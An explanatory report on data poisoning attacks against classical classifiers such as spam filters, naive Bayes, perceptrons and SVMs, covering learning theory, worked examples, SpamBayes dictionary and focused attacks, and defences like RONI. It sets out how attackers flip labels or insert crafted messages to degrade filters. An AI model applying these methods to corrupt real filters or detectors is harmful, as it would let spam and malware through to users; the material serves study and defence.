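# Data poisoning attacks on classical machine-learning classifiers, and why their reported results are hard to compare

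## The classifiers, the attacker and the quantities that are measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. This report covers poisoning of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or tumours into malignant and benign. A learning algorithm derives a classifier's sorting rule from examples labelled with the correct category, so anyone who can add misleading examples or change the labels gains some influence over the rule.

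Practical poisoning attacks began in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known one to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters to 2008. Most research since then has concerned neural networks that recognise images, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. But researchers have also attacked each of the older, simpler classifiers now called classical: the perceptron, naive Bayes, the support vector machine, nearest neighbours, the decision tree and the random forest. They have published many accuracy figures for the damage, but these mostly can't be used to rank the classifiers.

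### A spam filter with ten messages

In a small example, a spam filter counts how often "free" and "meeting" appear in each of ten messages. These two counts are the message's features, the numbers that represent it in the classifier. Each message also has a label, spam or legitimate, assigned by a person who read it. Six of the messages form the training set, from which the algorithm derives its rule, and the other four form the test set. The test messages are kept out of training because a classifier could score perfectly on its training messages by storing them, and that score would not measure how well it classifies new ones.

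| Message | "free" | "meeting" | Label | Set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | spam | training |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | spam | training |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | spam | training |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | legitimate | training |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | legitimate | training |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | legitimate | training |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | spam | test |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | spam | test |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | legitimate | test |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | legitimate | test |

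Accuracy is the share of messages whose predicted label matches the true one. A filter that gets three of the four test messages right has a test accuracy of 75%. Message 10 is a friend's "Are you free on Friday?", and most of the classifiers get it wrong.

### How the six classifiers reach a prediction

A **perceptron** multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts spam if the total is above zero. Training starts with the weights and the constant at zero and goes through the messages one at a time. If the algorithm misclassifies a spam message, it adds the message's counts to the weights and one to the constant. If it misclassifies a legitimate message, it subtracts the same amounts. On the six training messages, taken in table order, it makes only two corrections (after messages 1 and 4), and its final score is 3 × "free" − 2 × "meeting".

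**Naive Bayes** uses word counts to estimate how probable each word is in each class. To classify a new message, it multiplies the probabilities of the message's words by the share of training messages in each class, and picks the class with the larger product. It is called naive because it treats words as if they occurred independently of one another. The spam in the training set contains "free" seven times and "meeting" once; the legitimate mail contains "free" once and "meeting" five times. Practitioners usually add one to every count so that an unseen word does not force a probability of zero. With that adjustment, "free" accounts for 80% of the words in spam and 25% in legitimate mail, so each "free" multiplies the odds of spam by 3.2, and each "meeting" divides them by 3.75.

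A **support vector machine** (SVM) in its basic form draws a straight boundary, as the perceptron does. Many lines may separate the two classes, and the SVM chooses the one with the widest empty strip on either side. Here the two word counts are equal on that line, so the SVM classifies a message as spam if "free" occurs more often than "meeting". Messages 3, 5 and 6 lie at the edge of the strip. Examples further back could move without shifting the line, as long as they stayed out of the strip. Common variants allow some training errors but penalize them, or use a function called a kernel to draw curved boundaries.

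The ***k*-nearest-neighbours** method stores the training set instead of deriving a rule from it in advance. To classify a new input, it finds the *k* closest stored examples and predicts the label that most of them have. With *k* = 3, the neighbours of message 8 are messages 3, 1 and 6. Two of these are spam, so the prediction is spam.

A **decision tree** is a sequence of tests on single features. The algorithm finds the feature and threshold that best separate the labels, splits the training set there, and repeats the search within each part until all or nearly all the examples in a part have the same label. Here the tree needs only one test, which labels a message as spam if "free" occurs two or more times.

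A **random forest** is a collection of such trees that classifies by majority vote. Each tree grows from its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and each split considers only a random selection of the features. If the training set has six messages and each sample consists of six draws, any particular message is missing from the samples of about a third of the trees.

### The damage from one wrong label

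Suppose an attacker changes the label of message 3 from spam to legitimate, and the owner retrains each classifier. The clean baseline is the test accuracy of the same model trained on the unpoisoned data. The accuracy drop is the clean baseline minus the test accuracy after poisoning, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Clean baseline | After the flip | Accuracy drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
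| Perceptron | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| SVM | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 3 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Decision tree | 100% | 50% | 50 |

(The random forest is missing because its result depends on the random draws.)

After the attack, the widest empty strip lies between messages that contain "meeting" and messages that don't, so the SVM's boundary moves there. The SVM then classifies message 8, which is spam but mentions a meeting twice, as legitimate. The decision tree ends up with the same rule and the same 50% accuracy, but its drop is twice as large because it had classified message 10 correctly before the attack and the SVM had not. A reader who saw only the final accuracies would judge the two equally damaged, while a reader who saw only the drops would judge the tree twice as fragile. Neither comparison is evidence about trees and SVMs in general,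 because with four test messages each error lowers accuracy by 25 points.

The zeros in the table are more misleading than the fifties. After the flip, both the perceptron and the nearest-neighbours filter let message 8 through. They also happen to classify message 10 correctly for the first time, the perceptron only because its score is exactly zero and the rule requires more than zero. Accuracy therefore stays the same, with one new error replacing an old one. A spammer who cared only about message 8 would have succeeded against all five classifiers.

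The remaining quantity is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. One flipped label among six is a rate of 17%. If the attacker had instead added a seventh message, the rate could be reported as 14% (one in seven) or 17% (one for every six clean messages). The gap widens as the attack grows. Inserting 300 examples into 1,000 clean ones gives 23% by the first count and 30% by the second, and both counts appear in published studies. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by this share into small (up to 10% of the training set), medium (up to 30%) and high. The band matters because an attacker who needs to control a third of the training data is in a very different position from one who needs a hundredth.

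### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning changes the training data, and therefore the model, whereas evasion changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes an evasion attack in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). A spammer had noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and filled an earlier, hidden one with the names of reputable websites to get the message past the spam filter. If the spammer had instead poisoned the filter's training data by having thousands of accounts report spam as legitimate, the filter itself would have changed for everybody's mail.

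People confuse poisoning with evasion, even in reference works. *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, a 2024 review by Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, includes a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle among the impacts of data poisoning. This was evasion, because the researchers who made the turtle altered the object and not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues make the opposite mistake by listing a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li as an early instance of evasion, although that paper is about malicious errors in training examples.

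In a system that keeps learning, one message can both evade the classifier and poison it. If the message reaches the inbox, it may enter the next training set with the label "legitimate".

### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

Both the NIST taxonomy and the survey by Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge. If a study omits any of these, readers can't fully tell what it tested.

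An indiscriminate attack aims to make the classifier less accurate overall. In computer security this is called an availability attack, because the owner has to switch off a filter that errs too often. A targeted attack aims only at chosen inputs. Flipping the label of message 3 was a targeted attack if the attacker did it to get message 8 delivered. In a backdoor attack, the model errs only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A spammer might insert training messages that contain a rare word and are labeled "legitimate", then put the same word into later spam. The filter would treat mail without the word as before. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test data, since someone has to place the trigger in the input.

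Accuracy is a sensible measure for the indiscriminate attack but a poor one for the other two, which succeed best when overall accuracy doesn't change. It is also the measure most likely to reveal the attack. An availability attack usually shows up in the performance figures that operators already monitor, as Vassilev and colleagues note, although the damaged model may be in service by then.

An attacker's capability is the set of changes they can make to the training data. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of existing examples but not their features. Insertion attacks add new examples, and other attacks alter the features of existing ones. In clean-label attacks, the attacker can control the features but not the labels, which an expert or an automatic system assigns afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the options with breast tumour records, where an attacker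 could relabel malignant cases as benign, add fictitious patients, or slightly alter the measurements of benign cells. Their scheme of seventeen attacks places targeted poisoning under label changes and backdoors under insertion, which ties each goal to one method. This seems too restrictive. An attacker may change the prediction for a chosen input by flipping labels, or by using clean-label examples if they cannot change the labels, so it is better to state goal and capability separately.

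The NIST taxonomy also covers attackers who control the model's parameters or the source code of the learning algorithm, as a contractor who trains a model for somebody else might. These attackers matter less for classical classifiers, because victims are usually assumed to train the model themselves on data that came partly from strangers. A dishonest contractor would also have little reason to mount an indiscriminate attack. Cinà and colleagues observe that a customer who checks the delivered model on their own validation set would notice the poor accuracy and refuse it.

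A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers study this case because it approximates the worst case and is therefore a hard test for a defence. Against the ten-message filter, a white-box attacker could retrain the model six times, once for each possible flip, and keep the most harmful one. With a thousand messages and a hundred flips, there are far too many combinations to try, so the attacker needs a method for choosing which flips to make.

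In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was built and can at most send it inputs and observe its predictions. The grey-box setting covers everything between this and the white-box setting. For example, the attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters, or may hold data that resemble the training data and know which features the victim extracts. Cinà and colleagues also specify whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model is meant to get wrong, which earlier work had left implicit, and they found that some attacks depend on this knowledge. Papers use the terms differently. Cinà and colleagues classify an attacker who trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for one that cannot be inspected, as black-box, while Vassilev and colleagues classify the same attacker as grey-box.

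### Where outsiders can reach the training data

All of this assumes that an outsider can influence the training data. With spam filters, one way to do so is through user reports. Bursztein writes that advanced spammer groups regularly report large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", and he counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Vassilev and colleagues date the efforts against Gmail to around 2016 and describe them as millions of emails sent to confuse the filter. Bursztein's is the first-hand account, and what he describes amounts to label flipping. He calls these events attempts and gives no figure for how much they changed the filter.

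A spammer can also carry out an insertion attack by sending mail and waiting for the filter to train on it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

Security companies share suspicious files through platforms to which anyone can upload, and some train their detectors on these files. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family on one such platform, VirusTotal. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74 and 98 percent similar. Someone had made them from one real sample using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of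 attacks on AI systems, several antivirus vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. The uploader did not have to label the files, because antivirus engines do that on such platforms. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues treat malware classification as a realistic setting for clean-label attacks.

Anyone who can send packets can add to captured network traffic. In the 2006 attack, Roberto Perdisci and colleagues generated suspicious traffic with fake regularities, and the signature generator, Polygraph, built its signatures on those. Detectors that guard industrial plants have a related weakness, also described by Vassilev and colleagues. Sensor readings drift as a plant ages, so operators retrain the detector on data from normal running. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect this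 data can train the detector to accept them, so the real attack later goes unnoticed.

It is hard to say how often poisoning attacks happen. Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning, while Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to mount in practice because they require some control over training. The incidents Vassilev and colleagues list all involved systems that operators kept updating with fresh data after release. A fairly easy precaution for such systems, suggested by Gmail's case and recommended by Bursztein, is to limit how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute. This in effect caps the poisoning rate, at least until the attacker acquires more accounts.

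## Noise theory, the perceptron and naive Bayes spam filters, from 1985

Capping how many examples one person can contribute helps only if the permitted share can't do much harm. Computer scientists studied the worst-case harm long before anyone attacked a spam filter. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which became the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. The learner receives random, correctly labelled examples and must return, with high probability, a rule whose error on new examples is below a chosen value, ε.

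A year later Valiant added an adversary. With probability η, the adversary replaces each training example with any input and any label. It knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. This is an extreme white-box setting, and η is the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set.

Valiant suspected that learning was possible only at very low rates of such malicious noise. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved that once the noise rate η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, regardless of how much data or computing time it has.

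### Two worlds with the same training data

A simplified version of the proof uses only one ambiguous kind of email. Suppose one message in ten is an invoice from an unknown company, and the filter can't distinguish between these invoices. In world A they are all spam, and in world B they are all legitimate. The rest of the mail is the same in both worlds.

Suppose a filter's owner collects 1,000 correctly labeled messages, including 100 invoices. Invoices are spam in world A and legitimate in world B. In each world, an attacker adds 100 more invoices with the wrong label. The training set is therefore identical in both worlds, with 900 other messages, 100 invoices marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate. A filter that blocks invoices misclassifies 10% of all mail in world B, and one that delivers them does the same in world A.

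The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 messages, which is 9.1%, or 0.1/1.1. The denominator is 1.1 because the rate is a share of all messages, clean and poisoned. As a share of the clean messages alone, the poison is 10%, the same as the error it forces. Collecting more mail doesn't help, because 1.1 million messages would split in the same proportions. Below the bound, more data does help, but according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the amount needed grows at least with the inverse square of the gap between the rate and the bound, so halving the gap multiplies the requirement by about four.

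Kearns and Li's proof uses four kinds of example because they require low error on positive and negative examples separately. Solving their formula for the error shows that an attacker who controls a share η of the training examples can force an error of η/(1 − η). That is 1.01% for a share of 1%, 11.1% for 10% and 42.9% for 30%.

These figures limit what a learner can guarantee over all possible data. The damage on a particular dataset can be smaller, because spam and legitimate mail may differ in so many ways that 100 false invoices change nothing. A learner that searches for the rule that disagrees least often with its training set can keep its error close to η/(1 − η), but for many kinds of rule nobody knows a fast way to do that search. Practical classifiers use faster methods, and their error can be far higher.

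### Coin tosses and chosen examples

This bound does not hold for rules that make random choices, although Kearns and Li wrote that their results did. In the invoice example, a filter that tosses a coin for each invoice misclassifies half of them, or 5% of all mail, in both worlds. For one class of rules, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a randomised strategy that tolerates a rate of almost 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 16.7% when ε is 10%.

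Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, settled the general question by showing that a randomised learner can achieve an error arbitrarily close to half the old limit, ½ × η/(1 − η), with a reasonable amount of data, and that no learner can do better. Blanc also shows that an ordinary, non-random rule can do about as well if no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data.

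In Valiant's model, chance decides which examples the adversary can replace. An attacker who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt is stronger, and theorists call the result nasty noise. Against this attacker, the best error guarantee for a deterministic rule is 2η, even if the attacker can change only labels. Suppose invoices make up 200 of 1,000 messages. An attacker who flips the labels of 100 invoices leaves their labels evenly split whether invoices are really spam or legitimate, so corrupting 10% of the labels can force an error of 20%. Each flip counts twice because it removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. Blanc proves in the same paper that randomised rules lower the limit for label flipping to η.

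The gap between malicious and nasty noise can be much wider for learners with realistic computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) link both kinds of noise to data poisoning. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct classes of rules that a fast learner can master despite malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast learner can predict with 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The construction is artificial, but it means that results for attackers who corrupt random examples don't automatically carry over to attackers who choose which examples to corrupt.

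### Random flips

If labels are wrong purely by chance, learning is possible at any error rate below one half. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved this in *Learning From Noisy Examples* for a process that flips each label independently with probability η. In the invoice example, a 20% rate of random flips would leave about 80 of the 100 genuine invoices correctly labelled, a large enough majority that the two worlds would still look different.

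Their general argument compares how often each rule disagrees with the noisy labels. The correct rule disagrees only where a label is wrong, so its disagreement rate is the noise rate η. A rule with true error *d* disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Its rate is *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η). If η is below one half, every bad rule disagrees more often than the correct one, so the learner can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements.

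The noise shrinks the gap between good and bad rules, but closes it only when half the labels are wrong and therefore contain no information. For a rule with an error of 10%, the gap is 6 percentage points when 20% of labels are wrong and 2 points when 40% are. Since the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, the learner needs about nine times as much data at 40% noise as at 20%.

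An experiment that flips labels at random therefore tests something much milder than an attack. If a classifier keeps its accuracy with 20% of its labels flipped at random, that is no evidence that it would survive an attacker who chose the same number of flips. If it loses a lot of accuracy, the labels may still contain enough information to recover the correct rule, and the cause may be a small training set or a method that doesn't minimise disagreements with the labels. Repeating the experiment with more data would help to distinguish these causes. Angluin and Laird's guarantee also assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner can choose, which is rarely true of real email.

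### One long message and the perceptron

The perceptron is one fast method that falls short of the theoretical limit. Let *x* be the list of word counts in a training message, and let *y* be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. If the perceptron misclassifies the message, it changes the weights from *w* to *w* + *yx* and the constant from *b* to *b* + *y*. This adds or subtracts every word count, so a long message moves the boundary further than a short one.

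On the small spam filter's six training messages, the perceptron's score settled at 3 × "free" − 2 × "meeting". Suppose the training set also includes message 11, a spam message that contains "free" ten times and doesn't contain "meeting". If message 11 is labeled correctly, the filter's test accuracy is 75%, whether the message comes first or last in training.

Now an attacker flips the label of message 11 to "legitimate". When the perceptron reaches this message at the end of its first pass, the score is 30, so it subtracts ten from the weight of "free" and one from the constant. The new score is −7 × "free" − 2 × "meeting" − 1, which is negative for every possible message, so the filter delivers everything. No other training message could have moved the weight of "free" by more than three.

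Further training does not repair the damage. On a plot of the two word counts, message 3, which is spam, lies inside the triangle formed by messages 5, 6 and 11, all of which now have the label "legitimate". A straight line can't have the three corners of a triangle on one side and a point inside it on the other. Whatever the weights, at least one training message is misclassified, and it triggers another correction on the next pass. Training never settles, and the accuracy depends on when it stops:

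| Passes through the training set | Test accuracy, message 11 last | Test accuracy, message 11 first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |

The same flipped label therefore lowers accuracy by between 0 and 50 percentage points. The order of the examples and the number of passes may each matter as much as the attack, so a study of poisoned perceptrons needs to report both. Averaging the weights over all passes would make the result more stable. Scaling every message to the same length would limit the influence of long ones, but it would also put messages 1, 2 and 11 at the same point with conflicting labels, so training still would not converge.

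The theory of linear classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (2011) concerns data in which a line separates the classes with some space on either side, called the margin γ. Earlier fast algorithms could guarantee an error of ε only up to a malicious noise rate proportional to ε × γ. For an error of 10% and a margin of 0.1, that rate is 1%, up to a constant factor, compared with 9.1% in Kearns and Li's bound. Many standard linear methods minimise a convex penalty for errors, and the perceptron's corrections are steps towards reducing one. The paper uses a different kind of algorithm, which tolerates a somewhat higher rate than the earlier ones.

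### How SpamBayes scores a word

Naive Bayes has no training order to worry about, because it only counts. SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, counts the messages that contain a word and ignores repetitions within a message. Its raw score for a word *w* is

P(*w*) = *p* / (*p* + *q*),

where *p* is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and *q* is the share of the legitimate mail that does. A word that appears only in spam scores one, and a word equally common in both scores one half. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value.

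SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with the most extreme scores and ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It uses Ronald Fisher's statistical method for pooling evidence to turn these scores into two numbers, H and S. H is close to one if the words suggest spam, and S is close to one if they suggest legitimate mail. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

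Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker gets 101 more messages into the spam, each containing both of these words:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Thursday" | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| "amortise" | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Before the attack, both words were equally strong signs of legitimate mail. "Thursday" remains one afterwards, because 101 messages are few compared with the thousand that support it, but "amortise" has become a sign of spam. This kind of attack works mainly through uncommon words, and any one person's mail contains many of them.

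### From random words to poisoned counts

The first attacks on such filters, in 2003 and 2004, were mostly evasion. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter, presented two attacks at a conference in 2004 and described them again in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). The first added random words to a spam and got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. For the second, he sent 10,000 versions to a single user, with a hidden image that reported back when a message got through. He then trained a second filter of his own on the results and found a small set of words that worked. This attack gets cited as poisoning, although he trained his own filter rather than the victim's. Switching off remote images defeats it.

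Actual poisoning appeared the same year, in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added about 100 words, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English, to each spam message in a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. The filter learned to associate ordinary English with spam. Its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. The precision of a version that discarded uninformative words fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

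The loss looks larger when measured by precision than it would to a user. The figures imply that the filter rejected roughly 87 of the 2,412 legitimate messages (3.6%) before the attack and 235 (9.8%) afterwards. After the attack it also caught every spam message, because the test spam contained the added words too. Stern and colleagues doubted that the attack would work in practice, because all the major spammers would have to take part. Anyone who kept sending ordinary spam would get more of it delivered than those who cooperated.

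Graham-Cumming's own poisoning attack, published in 2006, aimed at the opposite error. He inserted spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, such as HLAHEJGE. These messages increase the total amount of spam but not the number of spam messages containing any real word, so *p* in the formula above falls for typical spam words and they become weaker evidence of spam. The filter trained on everything it received, using its own labels. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of spam it caught had fallen from 99.8% to just under 97%. That let through about 100 more of the 3,417 real spam messages, so the attack needed more than 3,000 messages for each extra one delivered. The filter also got slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, which seems fair.

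A few months later, Graham-Cumming helped to find an attack that needed far fewer messages. POPFile counts every repetition of a word, so a single message can shift its statistics as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) first used this for evasion, by adding the word "one" to a spam message 1,000 times. For poisoning, they sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", again 1,000 times. POPFile delivered them, and the user marked them as spam, as users are supposed to. The filter then classified a short, friendly email containing the three words as spam.

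The demonstration used one email and one user's filter, and the attackers had chosen the words to match. The probability printed for the poisoned result is identical, to six decimal places, to one printed for a different message, which suggests a copying error, but the mechanism is clear without that figure. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested capping how often a word counts within one message, which SpamBayes in effect already did.

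### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that SpamBayes was vulnerable to poisoning. They assumed that an organisation periodically retrains the filter on the mail it receives. Their attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and the attack emails always enter the training set as spam. This is an insertion attack without control over the labels, and it aims to make the filter block legitimate mail.

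The dictionary attack puts as many words as possible into each attack email. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it includes slang and common misspellings. On a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails based on the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of the legitimate mail. The filter can misclassify a legitimate message as spam or as "unsure", and the paper plots both but doesn't specify which errors the 36% counts. The attack hardly affected how the filter classified spam.

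Since half the mail was spam, losing 36% of the legitimate messages adds errors on about 18% of all mail. Kearns and Li's bound for an attacker who controls 1% of the training data is an error of about 1%. The comparison is rough because the bound assumes that some available rule sorts the clean mail perfectly. Still, most of the damage seems to come from how SpamBayes learns, not from a lack of information in its training set.

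The 1% figure is open to question because each attack email was enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 Usenet emails, or 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. At that ratio, the 101 emails in the 1% attack would have made up around three quarters of all the words. Counting messages fits the way SpamBayes calculates its scores, but an operator who looked at message size could easily have noticed the attack.

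The focused attack is harder to spot. It aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so the attack messages need only the words the attacker expects in it. Nelson and colleagues tested it on 20 target emails, with a training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, 32% of the targets were misclassified. Partial guesses are enough because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and lowers the others only slightly.

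The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%. Citing the printed figure would overstate the size of the attack nearly threefold.

A follow-up, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), added a third attack, which gets spam delivered to the inbox. In its abstract, the attacker has access to 1% of the *spam* training messages, compared with 1% of all training messages in the earlier paper. If half the mail is spam, 1% of the spam is half as many emails as 1% of all the mail.

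### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. RONI draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from mail the filter already has. It trains one filter with the new message and one without, and compares their errors on the validation set. It repeats this with five random draws and rejects the message if training on it increases errors too much on average.

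In the experiment, each dictionary attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. This is possible because the training set is tiny, and one message among 21 has a visible effect that it would not have among 10,000.

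RONI failed against the focused attack, whose messages looked like ordinary spam. The attack harms the filtering of a future email that isn't in the validation set, so RONI can't measure the damage. The same reasoning suggests two more weaknesses, which the experiment didn't test. An attacker could spread a dictionary over many messages, each harmless enough to pass. And if the existing mail already contained poison, the comparison would start from a damaged filter. RONI also takes considerable computation, with ten training runs for every incoming message, though each run is small.

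A second defence adjusted the thresholds for "legitimate" and "spam" to suit the poisoned scores. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but with 1% attack emails it marked almost all spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it.

Later attackers also tried backdoors. Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar consider such attacks on spam detectors that keep updating on new data in *A Textual Clean-Label Backdoor Attack Strategy against Spam Detection*. RONI would probably work poorly here too, since ordinary validation mail doesn't contain the trigger.

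### Naive Bayes with measurements

Gaussian naive Bayes is a common choice when the features are measurements rather than word counts. It models each feature's values within a class as normally distributed, and stores their mean and variance from the training examples.

Flipped labels mix examples from one class into the other. Suppose a fraction *a* of the examples labelled benign are malignant examples whose labels were flipped at random. The mean of the "benign" class then moves towards the malignant mean, to (1 − *a*)μ_B + *a*μ_M, where μ_B and μ_M are the true means of the two classes. If both classes had variance σ², the variance of the "benign" class rises to σ² + *a*(1 − *a*)(μ_M − μ_B)².

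In a hypothetical example, a classifier uses a single measurement that averages 12 in benign tumours and 18 in malignant ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The training set has 100 of each, and the classifier puts the boundary halfway, at 15. If an attacker relabels 20 random malignant tumours as benign, the "benign" class has 120 members, a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 3. The boundary moves up to 16. A second boundary appears at 28, beyond which the wider benign bell curve is higher than the malignant one, so the classifier now classifies values above 28 as benign.

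The table compares this attack with two others. It assumes that the training samples match the distributions exactly and that half of the new tumours are malignant.

| Attack | Share of the training set | Range classified as malignant | Malignant tumours missed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | above 15 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 20 random malignant labels flipped | 10% | 16 to 28 | 15.9% | 90.9% |
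| 20 largest malignant values relabelled | 10% | 15.6 to 20.5 | 21.2% | 87.5% |
| One "benign" example inserted at 112 | 0.5% | 14.4 to 22.0 | 5.8% | 91.3% |

Random label flips lower accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points but more than double the share of malignant tumours missed. Flipping the same number of labels on the examples with the largest values lowers accuracy by 5.8 points, and the classifier then misses many of the most extreme cases. The single inserted example increases the benign standard deviation from 2 to about 10 and lowers accuracy almost as much as 20 random flips. SpamBayes has no equivalent weakness, because one message can raise the count for any word by only one. A simple check for impossible values would stop the insertion but not either kind of label flip.

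Label flipping was extended to naive Bayes spam filters in 2021, with two attacks meant to let spam through without affecting legitimate mail. With 20% of the labels flipped, the share of spam the filter missed rose by "about 20%" on two collections, Spambase and TREC 2006c. If the filter missed 5% of spam before the attack, it could miss 6% or 25% afterward, depending on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. For TREC 2007, the reported figure is a test error of nearly 30%. This is the error rate on all mail rather than the increase in missed spam, so it can't be compared with the other two results without the clean baseline.

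## Support vector machines and optimised white-box attacks, from 2011

The people who attacked spam filters between 2004 and 2008 chose their poison by reasoning about how a filter counts words. In 2011, researchers began to compute poison from the equations that define the learning algorithm. They started with the support vector machine, which was very successful at the time and whose equations suit this calculation well.

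### How an SVM depends on its training points

An SVM gives each input *x* a score *f*(*x*) and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With a straight boundary, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* holds the feature weights and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

½‖*w*‖² + *C* × Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *y*ᵢ is the label of training example *i*, either +1 or −1. A small first term means a wide strip around the boundary. The second term adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the strip, and grows steadily as an example moves the wrong way. The constant *C* sets the price of errors.

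The solution always has the form

*f*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*.

Here *K* is the kernel, which for a straight boundary is the dot product, and αᵢ is a number between 0 and *C* that measures how much example *i* contributes. Examples outside the strip contribute nothing. In the ten-message spam filter, the score "free" − "meeting" comes from messages 3 and 6 alone, each with an α of one. Removing the other four training messages would not change the score. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* treats this reliance on a few examples as a security risk, because an attacker may be able to change their labels.

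The solution also changes smoothly as a training point moves, at least over short distances. Suppose a spam filter uses one measurement, the number of links per hundred words. The highest value among legitimate training messages is 2, the lowest among spam is 6, and the SVM puts the boundary halfway, at 4. If an attacker inserts a training message labelled "legitimate" with a value of 4, the boundary moves to 5, halfway between the new message and the nearest spam. Raising that message's value to 5 moves the boundary to 5.5.

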